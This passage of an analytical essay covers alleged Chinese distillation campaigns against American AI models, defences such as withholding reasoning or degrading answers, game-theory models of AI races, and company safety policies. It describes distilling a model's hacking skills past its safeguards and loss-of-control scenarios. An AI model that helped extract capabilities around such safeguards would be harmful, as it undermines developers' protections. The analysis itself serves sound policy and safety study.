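| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
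| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, but it also has the logs, and inventing specific numbers would be riskier than inventing a general complaint.

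The counts do not measure how much distillation took place, because some of the traffic had other purposes, such as writing software. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers and presented its answers as their own, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. DeepSeek's count was 80 times higher in July than in February, but part of the increase may come from better detection.

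### Kimi K3 and the warning of 8 September

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He published no evidence. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the claim and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

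The dates make Kratsios's claim unlikely. Because of the suspension in June, Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3. K3's pretraining must have been finished or nearly finished by then, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last rounds of fine-tuning, but hardly earlier. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes an anonymous commentator who says Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Anthropic's September report does not support Kratsios either. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Z.ai's, and describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Claude Opus. A campaign against Opus would still be distillation, and the government may have information that Anthropic lacks.

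On 8 September the US government made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data the company acquired through distillation.

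Some details in the agencies' warning are wrong or badly explained. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Eight of them came out after R1, and one of those, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek updated under the same names, but that would not explain why Sonnet 4.5 is on the list. These mistakes do not clear DeepSeek, but they are a reason not to treat the warning as independent proof. The agencies published no evidence that others could examine.

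### The replies

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson also called the geographical restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* criticized the agencies for giving no evidence. The ministry's statement defends distillation as much as it rejects the accusation, and it does not explicitly deny that the six companies collected answers from American models.

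The companies have said little, as a lawyer would advise whether or not the allegations are true. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported on the February allegations. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

Others find the complaint hypocritical. Fortune (2026) compared the February allegations with Anthropic's copyright settlement over books. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* compares the accusation against Alibaba with the music publishers' lawsuits against Anthropic. Anthropic says its use of lyrics is lawful. These comparisons matter for fairness, but not for whether distillation took place or how much it helped.

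### Defences

American companies limit who can use their models and how much. Anthropic monitors traffic for the large, repetitive volumes typical of distillation, blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident of the source, and can require users to prove their identity. Since April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about distillation attempts. Anthropic has asked Congress to make this sharing easier because it believes antitrust law now hinders it. In the Senate, Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to a defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs without permission.

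Companies also withhold their models' reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of the chain of thought since o1, and Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning. Anthropic added stronger protection for the full version with Fable 5.1, released around the beginning of September. A student model trained on summaries loses most of the tokens it could have trained on, though it can still learn from finished code and answers. Honest users also cannot check how the model reached its answer.

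A more aggressive defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies' suggestions include giving less detailed reasoning and switching to a weaker model without notice. This is risky when distillers are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it will flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, so about 92% of the accounts given worse answers will belong to ordinary customers.

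### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The agencies call distillation the core of the laboratories' strategy.

Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has reported, involved 151 million exchanges. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about 300 billion tokens, worth about $7.5 million at $25 per million, roughly what Anthropic charges for Opus's output. That is only 2% as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but the number of exchanges is nearly 200 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. So distillation could influence almost everything a model learns after pretraining. The laboratory still has to pretrain the base model on its own chips, and pretraining took 96% of V3's chip-hours.

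The gap in compute puts a rough upper limit on how much distillation has shortened China's lag. If American developers use four times as much compute on their best models, the formula linking compute to lag predicts a lag of nearly seven months. Most estimates put the lag at four to eight months, so little would be left for distillation to explain. If American developers use ten times as much, the formula predicts 11 months, and distillation, published methods and rented chips would together have to account for the difference of three to seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows the true ratio.

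Several observations could separate the answers.

| Observation | If distillation explains most of the progress | If it explains little |
|---|---|---|
| Lag after defences tightened in September 2026 | Grows as new models come out | Stays about the same |
| Skills that American companies guard most closely | Longer lag than in other skills | Similar lag |
| Published recipes, run without a rival's outputs | Much weaker models | Equally good models |
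| Base models before fine-tuning | Much longer lag than finished models | Similar lag |

The lag has not grown so far. Raschka measured it at 95 days for Kimi K3 in July and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, two months after Fable 5.1. But Moonshot may have collected the training data for K3.1 Pro before September, so models that start training later will be a better test. They should come out in 2027.

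By then the November rule against renting chips abroad will also be having an effect, so a longer lag alone would not show whether the cause was fewer chips or less distillation. Comparing the lag across skills might, because a shortage of chips should hurt what models learn in pretraining, such as broad knowledge, while losing access to teacher models should hurt coding and tool use first.

The best evidence that distillation matters comes from hacking. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, then had a longer lag in hacking than GLM-5.2, although the two estimates come from different tests and the difference could have other causes.

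R1 is the best evidence on the other side, since its training recipe seems to work without OpenAI's outputs. No comparable test exists for Kimi K3 or Qwen3.7, whose developers are accused of distilling on a much larger scale. Nobody can properly compare base models either, because American companies don't release their best ones.

Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese laboratories a few weeks to a few months, mainly in coding, tool use and reasoning. It explains little of R1 or of their ability to pretrain strong models. The estimate for 2026 is much less certain than the one for R1 because the reported campaigns grew quickly that year.

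### What American laboratories take from Chinese models

American developers also learn from Chinese models. Stanford's s1 began as an Alibaba model, and Cursor built Composer 2 partly on Kimi K2.5. Nvidia disclosed in 2025 that it had trained some of its Nemotron models on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was training a model code-named Avocado partly on outputs from Qwen and from open models made by Google and OpenAI.

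The ministry's charge of double standards is partly fair, because the technique is the same. But DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs. This difference affects whether a company broke an agreement, but Nvidia's models still depend partly on R1 even though the licence allowed Nvidia to distil it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to know how much they use Chinese models.

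## When parallel development becomes a race

Companies in two countries can release similar models in the same month without racing each other. In a race, each side's gains depend on being ahead, so each has a reason to speed up when the other does. Release dates alone cannot show that companies are racing, because the dates would look much the same if every company built the best model it could afford regardless of its rivals.

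### Races and other contests

The contest to land people on the Moon was a race because most of the prestige went to whoever got there first. The Soviet Union gave up its plans for a crewed landing in the 1970s, after American astronauts had walked on the Moon.

In ordinary competition, a company gains from doing better but can also prosper in second place. Customers choose AI models by price as well as quality, so a model that ranks fifth may still sell well. A country that is catching up gains from a capability even if another country had it first, and it would keep going if the leader stopped. It may even welcome the leader's speed, since each of the leader's successes shows that a capability can be achieved.

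An arms build-up looks more like a race, because each side adds weapons when the other does, but it has no finish line, and a country can feel safe while far behind. For decades China kept at most a few hundred nuclear warheads, which seemed enough to deter an attack, while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands.

A side that is developing a technology only to beat a rival could slow down if it learned that the rival had stopped. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work went on, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the finding. A mistaken belief about a rival had been enough to start a race, but by the time it was disproved, the project had other reasons to continue.

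### Two pay-off tables

Suppose the United States and China can each develop AI either carefully, taking time for tests and safeguards, or quickly. In each cell below, the American payoff comes first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better.

| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **United States careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, if China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If China goes fast, the United States gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. The United States therefore does better by going fast whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country that is certain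 the other will be careful still gains by going fast.

If fast development carries a danger that neither country can escape, such as losing control of a system, getting there first is worth less, say 2 instead of 4.

| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **United States careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them keep to their posts. If both countries are careful, neither gains by changing. If both go fast, neither gains by changing alone either, so they can get stuck at 1. What happens depends on trust. If the United States thinks China will be careful with probability *q*, care gives it 3*q* on average and speed gives it 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so care pays when *q* is more than one half. When winning alone is worth *w* instead of 2, the condition becomes

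*q* > 1 / (4 − *w*)

At *w* = 2.5 each country has to be 67% sure of the other, at *w* = 2.9 it has to be 91% sure, and from *w* = 3 upwards no amount of trust is enough.

The race also depends on the 0 that a careful country gets if it falls behind. If it got 2 instead, care would be the better choice in the second table whatever the other country did.

The two governments may also see different tables. If Washington believes the first table and Beijing the second, Washington goes fast regardless, and Beijing's best reply is to go fast too. One government's belief in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. (An agreement works by changing these numbers or by raising *q*.)

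### Racing to the Precipice

Unlike the tables, where a country is either careful or fast, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each of *n* teams choose a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

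A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added a risk of *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

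*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at *s* = 1 if that comes to more than 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To win, the runner-up would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*. That is worth doing only if its payoff from barely winning, *s* − Δ, exceeds its payoff from letting the leader win, *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.1 ahead takes a 90% risk of disaster.

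In a middle case, where each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones gamble. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Weight of skill, *μ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
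| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, development is always safest when teams don't know their positions in the race, because they have no particular reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide it. A leader who can see a rival just behind knows that it will. When each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams gamble, so a disaster requires every team to be weak, which becomes unlikely as *μ*, the weight of skill, grows. When teams can also see each other's skill, a disaster requires only that the top two be close. Full knowledge is safer than private knowledge only when both *μ* and the enmity between teams are low.

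AI companies fall somewhere between the last two columns. Each can see from rankings and test scores how close its rivals' released models are, but not what those rivals have in training.

The model simplifies a lot by assuming that there is one prize and one finish, that all teams dislike each other equally, and that cutting safety always increases speed. Parallel development casts doubt on the single prize. If a rival has the same capability a few months later, coming second is less of a loss, which amounts to a lower *e* and makes everyone more careful. But the same few months mean a small Δ, which makes the leader less careful. Since the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, halving both changes nothing. The short lag between the two countries is therefore neither good nor bad for safety by itself.

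### Prizes and a shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, directly models the speed of AI companies during the "takeoff period". This period runs from the first AI that automates the engineering side of AI research to one that beats human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

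Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize against a rival by e^*κ*. With Gan's value of *κ* = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stakes. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer.

Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. At the speed of the race, *V* is about 8.3%, so a month's delay by every lab would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Under a common rule, all labs would delay as long as *V* was above *r*, the 0.25% a month that they lose by getting their money later.

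A single lab does a different sum. Suppose there are three. If one of them delays for a month, the total hazard falls by only a third of 8.3%, or about 2.75%. The lab loses 0.25% to the wait and another 2.5% in its chances of the prize, which comes to 2.75%, so it has no reason to slow down. In general, racing labs stop speeding up where

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *π* is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half.

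Gan proves that a month of delay has to clear a higher hurdle when labs race than under a common rule, so racing labs go faster if *V* rises with research. Gan also proves that adding labs raises the hurdle further, from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Gan's third result is that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move everyone's frontier.

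| Case | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule would nearly stop capability research, which no company is likely to accept. The version with a limited delay is more realistic but achieves much less. Restraint by one lab achieves even less. If only one of three labs keeps to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

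Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to limit their speed. In the model, when every lab raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all the rest into research. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if labs with the same safety share follow a common rule.

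These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose *κ* so that the racing labs would spend exactly half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how large the prize must be to explain a race at that speed, but it cannot show that labs are racing. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize explains less than half of the extra risk on average, and the labs' disregard for the danger they impose on each other explains the rest. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes labs race at the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though the researchers were not asked to assume a race at full speed.

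The result about publication seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the two findings concern different kinds of knowledge. A lab that can see its rival's position but not its methods knows only that it is in danger of losing, while a lab that has its rival's methods can't fall behind. Chinese laboratories' detailed papers come closest to Gan's ideal, but they appear after the models are finished, and labs keep some research to themselves. Gan models labs in a single country, so the model does not show what happens when only one country's labs publish.

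### Evidence that close contests reduce care

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for this effect in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field is unusually well suited to the question because researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank. The database records dates and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so nobody has to judge quality by reputation.

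Hill and Stein used what researchers knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract. Structures near the top of this ranking were about 60% more likely than those near the bottom to be in a priority race, with two teams working on the same protein at once. Researchers also finished the top-ranked structures over two months faster, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

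Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins are worse because those proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only a tenth. The link between importance and poor quality was also weaker in the work of publicly funded consortia, whose job is to cover as many proteins as possible and which publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the cause, the link should have been just as strong there. In a survey experiment, scientists from several fields who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

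The incentive behind this was modest. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the team that comes second is nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper receives 21% fewer citations. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

The study is good evidence that people cut corners when they fear coming second, even for small stakes, but weaker evidence about AI companies. A sloppy protein structure endangers nobody, so biologists had no shared danger to restrain them. AI companies do face a shared danger, but they also compete for a far larger prize, and a second team could not correct some of their mistakes.

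### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have made their own safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

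Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its new policy dropped a requirement to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control, whatever other companies did. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The replacement is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If Anthropic has clear evidence that it has a highly capable model and a large lead over everyone else, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until the lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are careful, it will delay until it is as careful as they are. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing.

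These commitments fit the models surprisingly well. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. A player in a stag hunt would promise to be careful if the others are, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep that promise. Trust is again the obstacle, because Anthropic asks for strong evidence about its rivals, and they publish little.

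Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and some of its planned safeguards were more than any one company could carry out. The same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its rules on military use. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the threat and the change were connected.

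Anthropic also did not drop its existing safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and careless developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. The policies therefore show that companies expect competition to put cautious developers at a disadvantage and want room to respond, but not that any company has released a dangerous model because a rival had done so.

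Neither company's clause distinguishes American rivals from Chinese ones.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

American politicians talk as though the United States and China are in a race. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes senators of both parties using similar language. President Trump has said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Mint's *America versus China*. When DeepSeek released R1, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

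Talking about AI development as a race can do some of the same damage as an actual race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the two early on in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warning that the rhetoric itself could encourage people to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a US–China race "the most dangerous fiction" in a paper's title.

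Part of the case for calling the race a fiction concerns who benefits from the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American companies would mean falling behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Both men ran companies that stood to gain from lighter rules or government contracts, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

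China's official aims are ambiguous. Transformer describes the goal of the government's 2017 plan as becoming "a world leader" in AI by 2030, while The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* has it as "the world's AI leader". The Chinese text uses the phrase *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation. *Zhuyao* can mean "major" or "main", and Chinese has no articles to show which is meant, so the plan could be about either catching up or being ahead.

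The governments' chip policies are more informative. Washington licensed sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China, which it would not have done if it expected the winner of an AI race to take everything. Beijing held up most of those chips, though a government desperate to win would have let them in. Both governments seem to have weighed AI against other interests, such as Nvidia's sales and China's own chip industry.

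American companies fit the definition better. In the models, a leader's behaviour depends on whoever is closest behind, and that is usually another American company. On Arena in March 2026, for example, OpenAI was closer behind Anthropic than any Chinese company was. The companies also compete for the same investors, engineers and corporate customers. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Mint, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed slowing down just enough to stay ahead of China. If that is what they meant, the pressure to go at the present speed comes mostly from each other, and China sets only a limit on how far they could slow. (Trump called the proposal a "sick conspiracy".)

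But the rivalry between the governments is real. The Wall Street Journal reports that in the spring of 2024 Beijing pressed technology companies because American models were so far ahead. One leading company had calls from ten government agencies in one month. Regulators also simplified a process that had at one point required companies to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before releasing a model. A month after R1 came out, Xi Jinping met Liang Wenfeng and other executives and told them to concentrate on AI. That same month, Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

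This is direct evidence that China sped up in response to the United States. The evidence that it became less careful is weaker, since many of the rules it relaxed were meant to control political content. The response is also almost as consistent with catching up as with racing. DeepSeek, whose model changed the mood, had little help from the state.

Whether a lead matters enough to turn parallel development into a race depends on what AI turns out to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, which correspond roughly to different pay-off tables. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to speed up its own development, so that even a small lead grows until one country can disarm all the others. For them the pay-offs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. People who expect humans to lose control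 of such a system think that everyone loses, whoever builds it, so there is no advantage in being first. Those who expect AI to replace much human work without upsetting the balance of power see something close to ordinary competition.

The economist Jason Furman is closest to the last group. He thinks that being first will probably matter only in some areas, and that AI going rogue would be a problem for both countries, according to *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026). The record so far supports him, since the United States has been ahead by months throughout and has not turned its lead into a lasting hold over China. But that record is weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research, and ÓhÉigeartaigh himself, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, finds it plausible that a leader could at some point keep its advantage indefinitely.

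The two countries therefore meet the definition only in part. Each has reacted to the other's progress, but neither has acted as if everything depended on being first. However, enough officials on both sides believe in a race to make one more likely. Paul Triolo told The Wall Street Journal that an AI arms race becomes a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because neither side can trust the other to observe limits. In the stag hunt, this distrust corresponds to a *q* below one half. If either government came to believe the dominance doctrine, the first sign would probably be its decisions about chips. Washington moved somewhat in that direction in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, but Beijing made no similar move.

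## The argument that slowing down hands the lead to the other country

Much of the distrust between the two governments rests on the argument that if one country slows down, the other will take the lead. American officials used this argument in September 2026, after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. President Trump answered the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead and that winning would help with the risks, according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson then said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

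In its strongest form the argument has four premises, in which "we" stands for whichever country is making it.

1. The other country will build the same systems whatever we do.
2. It would be much worse for the other country to be first than for us to be first.
3. Our speed decides who is first, and by enough to matter.
4. The dangers that speed adds are smaller than the loss it avoids.

The conclusion is that we should not slow down. It depends on all four premises, but not on AI being safe. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may still want the more careful country to have it first and use the lead to make it safer.

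### Whether the other country will build it anyway

The best support for this premise is that Chinese companies have never been much more than a year behind their American rivals since 2023. Some also have the same ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive has named artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do, as his company's main objective, according to a headline cited by Amadori and colleagues. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Even Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

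The weak part of the premise is "whatever we do". China will almost certainly build systems like today's American ones, but it is much less certain to build the next ones on the same schedule if American companies slow down. Catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues. A Chinese laboratory that reached the level where the Americans had paused would have no proof that the next step was possible, no stronger American model to distil and fewer chips for its own research.

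American officials weaken this argument when they call distillation of American models the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. If Chinese progress depended that heavily on American models, it would slow down whenever American progress did. But distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories only weeks to months, so an American slowdown would slow them somewhat but not stop them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They see no clear sign of it in Beijing's public statements or actions, and less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. But public behaviour is limited evidence about a government as closed as China's, and in October 2026, the month they published, China's Commerce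 Ministry proposed export controls on leading models.

### Whether the other country's lead would be worse

The most serious American fear is permanent dictatorship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could let a totalitarian government last indefinitely, because the government could watch everyone and would no longer need people's cooperation. Even someone with a low opinion of American leaders can share this fear if they believe elections and courts make those leaders easier to remove than the Chinese Communist Party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else will matter" if Beijing takes the lead, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). Amodei has compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as quoted in Futurism's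 *In Excelsis AI*.

Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter.

Another objection is that winning the race could concentrate power inside the winning country. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence could overwhelm foreign armies, it would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. They might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services, and they could stage a coup far more easily. A race makes this worse, because the winner would have built the system quickly and in secret. Amodei accepts part of this argument,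 writing in January 2026 that the tools democracies need against autocracies could, "if taken too far", create tyranny at home.

This premise rests mostly on judgement. There is good evidence of how each government treats its critics now, but none of how either would behave if nobody could oppose it. The premise also loses its force if people lose control of the system, because who built it would then hardly matter.

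### Whether speed decides who is first

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up safety rules now in return for a lead "Regulation Sacrifice". He lists three reasons its supporters give for expecting the lead to last. Data centres cost billions, which keeps competitors out. Export controls deny the rival the best chips. Customers who have built their work around one company's models find it expensive to switch.

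Abiri replies that AI leads last only months, partly because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls so fast. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. His main measurement, a drop in the American lead on Arena from 9.3% to 1.7%, has the same flaw as Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure. But better measures also show a lead of months, so his conclusion fits the record so far.

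Short leads are a problem for the whole argument, because the more easily a rival can reproduce our results, the more certain it is to catch up and the shorter our lead. Suppose that in each month after we succeed, the rival has the same chance of succeeding if it hasn't already, and that it takes *m* months on average. Its chance of succeeding within *t* months is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

| Average lead, *m* | Rival succeeds within two years | Lead lasts at least a year |
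|---|---|---|
| 3 months | over 99% | 2% |
| 8 months | 95% | 22% |
| 2 years | 63% | 61% |
| 5 years | 33% | 82% |

On this model, someone who is 95% sure that China will succeed within two years should expect a lead of only eight months. A five-year expected lead would mean that China will probably take more than two years. A supporter of the argument who is nearly certain that China will succeed soon therefore has to believe that a lead of a few months matters a great deal.

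The size of the lead also determines how much a slowdown would cost. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and delays its own progress by *s* months. Chinese progress slips by a share *d* of that delay, because part of it depends on American results. The remaining lead is

*L* − (1 − *d*)*s*

With a six-month lead and *d* = 0, a six-month delay uses up the lead. With *d* = 0.5, a one-year delay does. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, and he writes that the United States could keep its lead through a coordinated slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto finds this plausible because he thinks China is too far behind to benefit. But a two-year delay leaves any of a six-month lead only if *d* is above 0.75, which is far more dependence than the evidence suggests.

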